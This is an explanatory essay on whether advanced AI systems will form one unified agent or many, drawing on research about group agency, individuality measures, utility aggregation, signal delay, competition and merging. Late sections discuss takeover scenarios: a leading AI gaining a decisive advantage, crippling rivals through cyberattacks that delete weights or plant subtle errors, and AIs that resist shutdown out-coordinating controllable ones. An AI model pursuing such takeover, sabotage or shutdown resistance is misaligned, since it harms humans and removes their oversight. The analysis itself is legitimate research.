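A policy belongs to a rational agent if some utility function makes it the best available choice, whatever the other mechanisms are. Even a stone meets this definition if its utility is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

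The investigator then writes a simpler model in which one decision-maker replaces the members, along with two translations. One converts the members' choices into the group's choice, and the other converts changes in the members' situation into changes in the group's. The simpler model is valid if two routes always lead to the same result:

- change the members' situation, see what they do, and translate that into a choice by the group;
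- translate the change first, and see what the single agent does.

Where chance is involved, the two routes must give the same probabilities. Requiring a match under interventions makes the test much harder to pass than requiring only a match with past behaviour, which many different models could achieve.

The factories pass at w = 1. If a tax lowers the first number in factory 1's utility from 4 to 3, a single owner would produce 0.33 there and 0.83 at factory 2, and the two agents do the same. But they also pass at w = 0. They then produce exactly what a single owner would if that owner collected both incomes but counted the harm to only one of the factories, and this stays true under any such tax. So two selfish agents can be predicted as if they were one agent with a goal that neither holds.

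Agents that share a goal can also fail such a test. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each receive 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. If the pair acted as one rational agent, they would always both choose option 1. But if each expects the other to choose 0, its best response is also to choose 0, so they can get stuck there. The pair passes if each agent chooses assuming the other will adapt to its choice, so the result depends on how the agents reason as well as on what they want.

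### An actor, a critic and a limit on emergence

The framework solves a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The system as a whole clearly seems to pursue reward, but neither of its two parts is maximising the reward itself. The actor chooses actions, and its score is the reward the critic predicts for them. The critic's score depends on how accurate its predictions are. A standard method for identifying incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence the state of the world that determines the reward.

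For example, suppose action A leads to a good state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 90% in the good state and 10% in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a 26% chance of reward from A and 66% from B, so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the reward chances of the two states, the predictions become 74% for A and 34% for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all values of these probabilities, in a model where the actor takes one action and the critic is already as accurate as possible.

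The single-agent model no longer matches the system if the critic stops learning. If someone froze the critic's predictions and then reversed the rewards, the actor would keep choosing B. The test doesn't check this intervention because the single-agent model has no variable for the critic. An engineer who plans to alter the critic separately needs the two-part model, even though the single-agent model predicts the intact system perfectly.

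The same paper shows that collective agency can't arise if none of the members' policies responds to changes in the other mechanisms. In that case, a valid single-agent model of the group cannot contain a non-trivial agent. The proof requires that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one, and that the translation between them never merges different inputs to the group's choice into one. Suppose a hundred fixed scripts buy steel whenever its price falls below a set level. If deliveries stop, they will keep ordering and paying, because none of them changes its rule when buying no longer brings steel, and grouping them together does not change this.

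A language model with frozen weights is a less clear case. It can read in its context that deliveries have stopped and then buy elsewhere. The modeller could treat this as a new policy or as the same policy with a new input, and the proposition would apply only in the second case. The proposition also can't be used to determine when responsive members will form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a fuller theory of that to future work.

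### Five countries and three ways of voting

Real groups will rarely match a single-agent model exactly, so we need to know how large the errors are. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on its level of pollution. Like a factory's utility in the opening example, a citizen's utility rises with their own country's pollution up to a point and falls with the square of the world total. The countries respond to one another until none of the votes would change.

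The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of that same form. The experimenters altered the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each set of alterations into a change in the countries' utilities. They trained it on 1,000 sets of alterations and tested it on 500 others. The baseline ignored the alterations and always predicted the original pollution levels.

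They tried three voting rules:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting.** Citizens report their utility functions, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. A system of payments makes honest reporting each citizen's best choice.
- **Median voting.** Each citizen votes for a level, and the middle vote wins.
- **Random dictator.** The country picks one citizen by chance and follows that citizen's preferences.

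| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was certain to be good because the sum of utilities of this form has the same form. A country under VCG voting therefore fits the single-agent model exactly, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guarantees a fit. The country behaves almost as if it had its own utility function, even though no citizen's utility function represents it.

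Under a random dictator, each decision is coherent because it follows one person's wishes, but the next may follow someone else's, so no fixed set of goals predicts them all. The single-agent model did worse than the baseline even though the experimenters gave it the citizens' average sensitivity to world pollution, which it would otherwise have had to estimate. An automated firm that handed control to a randomly chosen manager every morning might be equally hard to predict, even if each manager planned the day well.

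Jørgensen and colleagues present this toy setting as a proof of concept, in which they chose simplicity over realism. The simulated citizens have simple, fairly similar preferences and always vote in their own interest. The baseline is also weak, since any method that took account of the changed preferences would probably beat it. A stronger comparison would be with a network trained to predict pollution directly, without treating countries as agents. If that network did equally well, the low error would show that the countries are predictable, but not that treating them as agents helps.

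### Individuality as a link between past and future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) also rely on prediction, but not on goals or rationality. They wanted to identify biological individuals without assuming that an individual has a membrane or reproduces, since an ant colony or a microbial mat might count as one. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future.

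They measure this with entropy, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss whose result is already known has none. If Sₙ is the state of a system now and Sₙ₊₁ its state one step later, their central quantity is

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the present state is known. A* is therefore the number of bits of information that the present state provides about the next state. Krakauer and colleagues call it organismal individuality.

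Two further quantities take the environment into account. Colonial individuality, A, measures how much the system's present state improves a prediction of its future state when the environment's present state is already known. Environmental determination, nC, measures how much the environment's present state improves that prediction when the system's present state is already known.

An example with a lamp and a coin shows the difference. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and someone tosses the coin every minute.

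| Rule for the lamp | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| It is on after heads and off after tails | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| It changes after heads and stays the same after tails | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Under the third rule, the next state can't be predicted from the lamp or the coin alone, but the two together determine it completely. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in an earlier preprint with the same title, give this rule, known in logic as exclusive-or, as the standard case of joint dependence. The Santa Fe Institute, where several of the researchers work, gives more familiar examples. A whirlpool depends on its surroundings for its form, coral reefs and spider webs depend partly on theirs, and organisms carry much more of the necessary information themselves.

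The measure can also show when two agents should be treated as one unit. Suppose two instances of a model each have a notebook containing one random "yes" or "no", and they swap notebooks every hour. An instance's current notebook doesn't predict what its next one will contain, so each instance has an A* of zero. The pair has an A* of two bits, because the two notebooks together determine both of the next states. If the instances kept their own notebooks, each would have an A* of one bit and the pair would have two, so treating them as a unit would add nothing.

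The pair scores two bits in both cases, so a high score is not enough to mark a boundary. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A* and A can never fall as the system grows. Adding a third, unrelated notebook, for example, would raise the score to three bits. They suggest subtracting a penalty for size but do not specify what the penalty should be. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to groups of species and uses a stricter rule. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse.

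Finding such groups by checking every possible division is impractical for large populations. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. With one variable per instance, there are 1,022 divisions for ten instances and more than 10³⁰⁰ for the thousand in the company.

The score also does not measure agency. A large archive that nobody edits preserves its contents perfectly and has a high A*. A trading firm that reacts to every market movement may have a low A*, because its next state depends on prices it does not control. Researchers who apply information measures to groups of language models therefore need separate evidence about goals.

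### Telling copies apart

A measure based only on agents' internal states can wrongly count separate copies as one agent. If forty copies of the company's negotiator start with the same files and receive the same messages, each one's state may perfectly predict the other thirty-nine, although they have no contact. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) separates such copies by disturbing one and checking whether this affects another.

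He develops the idea for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update together by a fixed rule. A region transmits to a later region if someone could identify at least three-quarters of the possible changes to the first by examining the second. The two regions are separated if the later one reveals almost nothing about at least three-quarters of the changes. A threshold, k, sets how many bits of slack each definition allows, so separation can be stronger or weaker.

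One of Doubrovinski's results concerns a rule that sets each cell to 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and to 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the information in a square pattern spreads outwards in four directions. He proves that a pattern q cells wide has become four separate individuals by step q, and that each is an exact copy of the original whenever the number of steps is a later power of two. Even when their contents are identical, changing one no longer affects the others.

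The negotiator divides in much the same way. A change to its files on Friday, before the company copied them, would have appeared in all forty copies. A change to one copy on Monday stays in that copy unless the copy sends messages or writes to a shared memory. By this standard, there was one negotiator on Friday and there are forty on Monday, and it makes no sense to ask which is the original. If the forty all read a shared notebook, a change to one can reach the rest, and they no longer count as clearly separate.

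Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Even complete activity logs may therefore be insufficient to determine how many agents there were, and an investigator may have to rerun the system with something changed. His definitions would be difficult to apply exactly because they measure information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can calculate in general, and because they assume a system without randomness. The basic experiment of altering one instance's context and watching the others doesn't require that calculation or that assumption.

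### When majorities contradict themselves

Whether advanced AI systems would choose to merge is a separate question from whether they could combine their judgements and goals into a consistent set. Suppose three AI managers are deciding whether to change their company's steel supplier, and they agree to do so only if the new supplier is both cheaper and reliable.

| | Is it cheaper? | Is it reliable? | Should the company switch? |
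|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Manager 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each manager's views are consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it must accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

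A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements. The managers could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, in which case the company would switch supplier even though two of the three managers oppose it. They could vote only on the conclusion and have no collective view on the premises, but then the company could not explain its decision. Or an orchestrator could decide everything, which is consistent but no longer treats the members equally.

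The dilemma also disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Majority voting is then consistent, as *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows. The three managers can't be lined up this way. Managers 2 and 3 would have to stand at opposite ends to meet the condition on the premises, but that puts manager 1, who wants to switch, between two managers who don't.

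Instances of one model with a shared memory would often avoid the problem, because they would have the same evidence and tend to judge it the same way. The problem is more serious for a firm whose managers run on different models or can't share their evidence. Such a firm can still act consistently, but it needs a decision procedure that sometimes overrules most of its members.

### Adding up goals

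Members who agree about the facts may still want different things. The economist John Harsanyi showed what a consistent compromise between them has to look like. Suppose the preferences of every member, and of the group, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for maximising expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

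U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives a version of this for two parties who build a machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both parties. Each policy gives the parties a pair of expected utilities, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. The machine can also choose between two policies at random, which makes every point on the line between them available, so the available points form a shape with no dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights on the two parties' utilities for which the policy maximises the weighted sum.

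In the factory example, equal weights produce the single owner's outputs, and a larger weight on factory 1 would let it produce more at factory 2's expense. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it only partly answers Drexler's objection about adding up different agents' utilities. The agents would still have to bargain over how much each one's utility counts. A machine that ignored one party completely could also be Pareto optimal, as Critch points out, though that party would have no reason to agree to it.

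The weighted sum also requires the parties to share beliefs. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. They could instead, in effect, bet on the colour, with the robot giving the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to halving the cake.

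A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can't carry out this bet, because the colour doesn't change what cake is worth to anyone. It always gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is below one-third, halves the cake if her share is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her share is higher. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, it is indifferent between two of these options, but no way of choosing between them gives both parties 27.

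Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must change the parties' priorities as evidence comes in. Each party's priority is its starting weight multiplied by the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their priorities become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total, so she gets the whole cake. If the robot later made a second observation to which Alice had again given 0.9 and Bob 0.1, her priority would be 81 times his.

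Critch shows that the robot still behaves as one agent, in the sense that its policy is the best one for a single agent who is unsure whether Alice is right about both the facts and the goals, or Bob is. An observer who didn't know about the agreement would think that evidence about the colour of a cake had changed what the robot wanted. A test that assigned the robot one fixed preference about who gets cake would make wrong predictions, even though the robot followed a single plan throughout.

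The agreement depends on control as well as on goals and beliefs. Once the robot has seen red, Bob expects to get nothing and would like to renegotiate, so the policy stays in place only if he cannot reprogram the robot by himself. The parties must also know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought that Bob had seen something she had not, she would want to learn from him before betting against him. The parties may also have reason to lie about their beliefs or utilities, and Critch leaves designing a procedure that rewards honesty to later work. His model also assumes a clear division between the machine and the world, an assumption he calls "highly inappropriate when the machine may be copied or simulated".

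## Theoretical arguments on whether either end can be reached

The parts of a unified agent share information, and information takes time to travel. If the company had one instance in London and another in Sydney, each would learn some things a fraction of a second before the other could. So no system that occupies more than one place can meet the definition exactly. It might still come close enough that the difference does not matter, unless the gaps in what its parts know eventually cause those parts to diverge.

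### Delay and local knowledge

*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, an essay from 2021, argues that advanced AI systems will come to consist of many agents. The world keeps changing, so an advanced AI system has to keep learning after its release. Some of the information it needs can only be collected locally, such as the state of a port in Chile. Moving all the data to a central processor takes time and energy, so the system will probably process some of it on the spot and send summaries to the centre. Different parts of the system will then know different things at any given moment. The essay argues that these parts will develop separate identities, with their own goals and strategies, until it is more useful to analyse the system as many agents than as one.

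The essay's author presents this argument as a sketch rather than a proof, and accepts that a single super-system could still exist in some sense. One could object that a system able to simulate the whole world would no longer need local data. The author replies that modelling the world would take exponentially long because it belongs to a class of problems called NP. However, nobody has proved that problems in this class take that long. A simpler reply is that a simulation needs accurate starting data, which has to be collected locally.

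The size of the gap depends on how fast the system thinks. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to travel through optical fibre to the opposite side of the Earth. To a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human one, that delay would feel like 100 seconds. A radio signal to Mars might take ten minutes, which would feel like a week, and waiting for the reply would feel like another.

| Speed compared with a human mind | Across a 200-metre data centre | To the opposite side of the Earth | To Mars |
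|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 microsecond | 0.1 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 millisecond | 100 seconds | 1 week |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 1 second | 28 hours | 19 years |

It is already realistic for AI to produce text a thousand times faster than people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, estimates that the fastest current models produce a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while people exchange roughly one word per second. Larger models are slower, and writing speed is not the same as thinking speed, but 1,000 is a reasonable working figure.

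Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes over one step of processing:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a step takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1. The higher S is, the more steps one part completes while waiting for a signal from another. Sandberg reasoned that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. A similar mind running at human speed could therefore extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before light-speed delays slowed it down. By the same arithmetic, a mind 1,000 times faster could extend 30 kilometres, and one a million times faster 30 metres.

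Sandberg also sketched some much larger machines. One is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, whose processors switch every trillionth of a second. Its S is about 4 × 10¹⁰, so a processor could complete tens of billions of steps before a signal arrived from a distant part. Another is a swarm of processors around the Sun at the Earth's distance, where signals between distant processors take 660 seconds on average and S is about 7 × 10¹⁴. If every processor had to wait for signals from all the others, neither machine could function as one mind.

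### One plan at a slower pace

Sandberg did not conclude that very large minds must break up. People experience themselves as single minds even though the human brain contains processes much faster than the mind as a whole. The brain's low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. A larger mind might have more layers. The company could have one instance at each port that reroutes cargo every second, regional instances that review the routes every hour, and a centre that sets prices once a day. The centre's slowness would not be a problem, because none of its decisions would need to be made quickly.

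A later post by Sandberg, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates the pace at which a planet-sized machine could keep all its parts in step. A signal needs up to 0.04 seconds to cross a machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, which allows 25 steps per second. Large machines also have a reason to run slowly, because doing so produces much less heat. For one proposed type of circuit, running at 3% of full speed would cut heat output a thousandfold, so a machine without active cooling could have a radius of 470 kilometres instead of 470 metres. But each synchronised part could grow only about 32 times wider while the whole machine grew 1,000 times wider. The machine would then be less unified as a whole, because it would contain about 32,000 times as many of these parts.

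These calculations concern timing, but the 2021 essay's conclusion also depends on parts with different information acquiring different goals. The author reasons that parts cooperate closely when whatever happens to one also happens to the others. A toxin that enters one part of a body harms the rest, so even a selfish organ would benefit from protecting its neighbours. Parts with weaker links have less reason to cooperate, and might tell each other about tomorrow's weather but not about their own security.

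The essay gives the example of a system that sends part of itself to a distant corner of the universe, then makes important changes to its plans while that part is away. When the part returns, it and the main system may each suspect the other of plotting against it, and so withhold sensitive information. It is then hard to call them one system. But the suspicion is reasonable only if the goals of one of them could have changed. If the part's weights had stayed frozen, the main system could check them against its own copy and read the part's files. This would not help if the part had kept learning while away, as the essay assumes any advanced system must. The argument is therefore strongest for parts that learn by themselves for long periods.

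Parts that follow the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, can also act together without messages. Suppose the company has offices on Earth and Mars, and both have a policy of delaying shipments after a large solar flare. Each office sees the flare within minutes and delays its ships, knowing that the other will do the same. But a shared policy can't replace messages about events that only one office can see. If a mine collapses on Mars, the office on Earth can't respond until the news arrives.

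How much that ignorance matters depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. Ten minutes of events on Mars would rarely affect a year-long steel contract. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do a week's thinking in those ten minutes, but mines and ships would still operate at their usual speed. The two offices would differ more in their conclusions than in their knowledge of events, and they could compare those conclusions before making any decision that could wait.

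Human empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months and sometimes a year, and Millidge expects a supermind to manage at least as well. For a mind 1,000 times faster than a human one, a four-hour signal from Neptune would feel like more than five months, so the comparison covers all the planets. It does not cover the Oort cloud, a shell of comets that extends to about a light-year from the Sun, because a message from its outer edge would feel like it took 1,000 years. Empires were also far from unified agents, since governors pursued their own interests and some colonies broke away. Their survival is better evidence that one authority can rule across long delays than that distant parts will keep the same goals. Delay makes exact unity impossible at any distance, but parts within the solar system could come close to it if their goals do not drift as they learn.

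### Selection and sameness

Independent agents might disappear because competition favours one way of behaving over all the others. Millidge models this with a formula:

p(π) ∝ exp(βS(π))

Here π is a policy, p(π) is the share of the population that follows it, and S(π) is its fitness, meaning how well it does in competition (a different quantity from Sandberg's S). The number β measures how strongly selection favours fitter policies. The ratio of two policies' shares is exp(β × the difference in their fitness). If the difference is 0.1, the fitter policy is 2.7 times as common as the other when β is 10, and about 22,000 times as common when β is 100. As β increases without limit, only the fittest policy survives.

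Even under the strongest selection, several policies can survive if they are exactly equal in fitness. For example, two programs that differ only in the names of their variables do the same work, so selection favours neither. Under weaker selection, policies that are nearly as good as the best can also survive. If selection allows a loss of fitness of up to ε, a policy can differ from the best one in a given direction by roughly √(ε/λ), where λ measures how sharply fitness falls in that direction. With ε at 0.01, the policy can differ by only 0.1 units where λ is 1, but by 10 units where λ is 0.0001. Agents could therefore remain very different in ways that hardly affect their fitness.

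The model concerns how similar agents are, but agents with identical policies can still be independent. A conclusion about independence requires the further premise that agents under common control do better than agents that control themselves. Even then, the model predicts that independent agents disappear completely only in the limit of unlimited selection.

It also assumes that a policy's fitness stays the same however many others adopt it, but fitness often depends on what rivals do. A predator that becomes very good at hunting reduces the supply of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it. This creates an opening for animals that hunt something else. AI traders might face the same problem if they all pursued the same customers.

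Suppose policy A has a fixed advantage of 0.1 over policy B, but each becomes less fit as it spreads. A's fitness is 1.1 minus its share of the population, and B's is 1 minus its own share. The table compares this with the case where fitness is fixed.

| β | A's share if fitness is fixed | A's share if fitness falls as a policy spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 73% | 54% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 55% |

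When 55% of the population follows A, both policies have a fitness of 0.55, so even unlimited selection cannot increase A's share. Millidge notes that stronger selection keeps the mixture stable. He adds that some populations of this kind never settle and instead cycle or fluctuate chaotically. Variety can therefore survive intense competition, but only where a policy's fitness changes as it spreads.

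### Copying every strategy

Competition would not preserve a variety of independent agents if greater intelligence gave an agent an advantage whatever its rivals did. Humans, for example, cannot outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they can build cars, submarines and machine guns. According to the strategy-stealing argument, if a more intelligent AI system can use every strategy available to its rivals and some others as well, it never has to do worse than they do. The leading system could put its own specialist in every niche, so the world might contain a great variety of minds that are all under one system's control.

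The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a version for AI in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with different goals controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, then by symmetry every group should end up with as much influence as the system, and the humans together would keep 99% of the influence.

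Taylor argues that copying leaves the distribution of power unchanged because everyone can do it. Copying concentrates power only if one system can copy its rivals but they cannot copy it. Millidge's argument therefore depends on a lasting difference in ability, and the case for one mind absorbing all the others weakens if rivals can study the leader's methods and catch up.

Some strategies also depend on who uses them. Someone cleverer than the American president could issue the same orders, but nobody would obey. A rival could learn to negotiate exactly like the company's steel supplier but would still lack the supplier's mine. Conditions also change, so a strategy that brought one agent to power may not work for the next. Millidge also points out that a more intelligent system may take more computing power than its improvements are worth, for example when a small model can already control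 a furnace almost perfectly. And general ability may not include every special skill, since a person with an IQ of 145 is not better at every intellectual task than everyone with an IQ of 130. Millidge thinks this matters less for AI systems, which seem able to learn almost any skill about equally well.

A few years ago, Millidge argued strongly that specialisation would become more important as AI advanced. He now says that recent years have convincingly falsified this, because large general systems have become more dominant. If the trend continued indefinitely, he sees few built-in barriers to a single dominant system. The failed forecast weakens the case that different tasks will need different models. It is weaker evidence about control, because a single general model can run as 1,000 instances with separate owners. It also does not show whether owners of equally general systems would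 find it worth giving up their independence.

Strategy stealing removes every advantage of independent agents only if the leading agent can copy everything they do. If it could copy nearly everything, its rivals might still keep a few areas, such as a mine or a legal office, where their remaining advantage outweighs the drawbacks of staying separate.

### What one mind could not reproduce

Millidge calls that remaining difference the internalisation gap. It is the benefit of separate minds that one mind could not reproduce by running subordinate minds inside itself. Suppose the company can buy forecasts worth 100 from ten independent firms or get forecasts worth 97 from ten forecasters of its own. The gap is 3. If contracts and checks make the firms cost 5 more than internal forecasters, the company will still do the work itself. Independent agents therefore stay in business only if the gap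 exceeds the extra cost of dealing with them. Better communication would lower the cost of both running subordinate minds and trading with outsiders, so Millidge doesn't predict which will gain more.

The gap may be large in research. Singer and Garzino Demo draw on a mathematical result published by Hong and Page in 2004. On difficult problems, a group whose members search in different ways can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because one member can often continue where another gets stuck. Groups can also divide up conflicting aims. Some researchers stay close to the evidence while others pursue unlikely ideas, and it is hard for one investigator to do both well. Singer and Garzino Demo think AI agents would gain at least as much from this as people do, at a lower cost.

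But these are benefits of variety, and a supermind could run cautious and speculative researchers of its own. The gap would remain only if central control itself did some harm. For example, the centre might close every project with poor early results, a policy that could have ended the work on bacteria and ulcers. A centre that could commit itself to not interfering would avoid most of this harm. Millidge imagines a similar arrangement, in which a supermind sends out semi-independent explorers and reabsorbs them much later.

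Those explorers would have distinctive knowledge but would lack what Millidge calls sovereignty. An agent is sovereign over the parts of itself that no other agent can change at will. The company's steel specialist might work undisturbed for six months and develop habits found nowhere else in the company, but if the centre could erase those habits at any time, the specialist would not be sovereign over them, even if the centre never did so. Present language models have no sovereignty in relation to their developers, who can change both their weights and their context.

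It would be hard for any software agent to become completely independent. Whoever owns the computer it runs on can usually alter or stop it, and an intruder may be able to do the same. Millidge considers a cyberattack the quickest way for a leading AI system to cripple its competitors. The attacker could delete their weights or introduce small errors that their developers would struggle to find. He thinks defence generally has the advantage in cybersecurity but suspects that a superintelligent attacker would be very capable. Complete independence would require a system that nobody could break into, but agents could still be independent for most practical purposes if rewriting them were not worthwhile.

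Agents could remain sovereign if integration brings little benefit or if competition is weak enough for less efficient arrangements to survive. Developers might also build AI systems that value the individuality of others, but Millidge thinks this too would require weak competition, since selection might otherwise eliminate such systems. A supermind would see growing sovereignty among its parts as a fault and try to prevent it.

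### Merging by choice

Independent agents might also give up their independence voluntarily. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and employees to act in the owners' interests.

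Two AI systems might avoid that problem by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would need to verify the new system's goals only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what an existing AI system is running. If trading used 5 units of the pair's resources a year and merging used 40 units once, merging would use less over any partnership that lasted more than eight years. He suggested that any society of AI systems might therefore merge into a singleton, which in this case would also be a unified agent.

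Systems unable to combine in this way could each modify themselves to pursue the same compromise, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

An example from the discussion of Dai's later work shows why enforcement matters. Two countries, A and B, know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's total chance of being conquered to 99%, so B has no reason to accept the die. A jointly built system that already controlled both sides' weapons could enforce the bargain, because A could no longer attack.

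Dai's argument depends on the parties being able to verify what the new system will pursue. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that future AI systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine. Reading another system's code might then reveal as little about its intentions as an MRI scan reveals about a person's. Building the new system together helps less if its goals come from training, because both parties could watch every step and still not know what goals the finished network had.

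Defenders of the argument reply that competition may favour AI systems with goals that others can inspect, because such systems could merge and coordinate better. They would have this advantage only if they were nearly as capable as systems with goals that nobody can inspect. Systems that wanted to merge would also have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, which the theorems on combining goals do not settle, and they would need a safe way to hand over control. One proposal is to build the new system at a site both can monitor and transfer resources to it gradually before the originals shut down, but neither original would want to shut down first.

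Human oversight could be another obstacle to merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not, or that does so on different terms, because the merged system could not honour both arrangements. He worries that this would put the controllable systems at a disadvantage. He also argues that AI systems that can merge will not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Robin Hanson had hoped that AI systems would keep such laws and that the same laws would protect humans' property.

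A successful merger would give the parties identical goals and fully shared control, though signals would still take time to reach distant parts of the merged system. If the parties could verify each other's goals only roughly, they might prefer a partial merger. For example, they could give a joint system control of their weapons while each kept its own research and money.

### Coalitions against a leader

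A system that could not persuade its rivals to merge might overpower them instead. Millidge argues that a leading AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to take control of the world, only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. If every system doubles in capability every T months, a leader that is L months ahead stays 2^(L/T) times as capable as a follower. With a six-month lead, it is 1.4 times as capable if doubling takes a year and 64 times if doubling takes a month.

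Millidge wrote in January 2026 that training an AI system's successor commonly takes three to six months. If each new generation doubled capability, a six-month lead would make the leader two to four times as capable as its nearest rival. He thinks improving AI probably has diminishing returns, in which case followers would gradually catch up. He is unsure about this, because a system might improve in ways that need no retraining, such as learning new skills as it works or rewriting the software around its network.

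A leader might still win slowly, without any decisive moment. Larger systems have more resources to invest, so a small early advantage can compound. In human organisations, internal conflict and poor communication eventually limit this growth. Millidge expects both problems to be much smaller in AI systems, partly because these systems could exchange internal data at terabytes per second. He compares the result to strategy video games such as *Civilization*, in which a player who gets ahead of the computer-controlled empires usually keeps extending their lead.

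The outcome changes when several people play against one another. Once the others see that the leader will soon be unbeatable, they join forces. After many shifting alliances, the game often settles into two blocs of almost equal strength. AI systems could do the same. If power adds up, two followers can together outmatch a leader 1.4 times as strong as each of them, but outmatching a leader 64 times as strong would take more than 64 followers. The argument therefore depends on the leader's advantage staying small until its rivals have organised.

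Balancing also depends on the rivals being willing to organise. The second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one together, but they rarely try. Millidge accepts that balancing is easier in games, where players can communicate instantly and care mainly about winning. He suggests that coalitions became the main limit on empires in Europe only around the 17th and 18th centuries, once states could hold large territories without frequent revolts. AI systems might also prefer to divide resources in proportion to their power instead of maintaining a permanent stalemate.

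Coalitions help several powers survive, but those powers need not be many independent agents. Members of a bloc have to trust one another's promises to fight, and those that can verify each other's goals may find it safest to merge. The two blocs left at the end of the game might therefore each be a supermind. Millidge thinks several powers are more likely than one, but calls confident predictions foolhardy.

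### Distance

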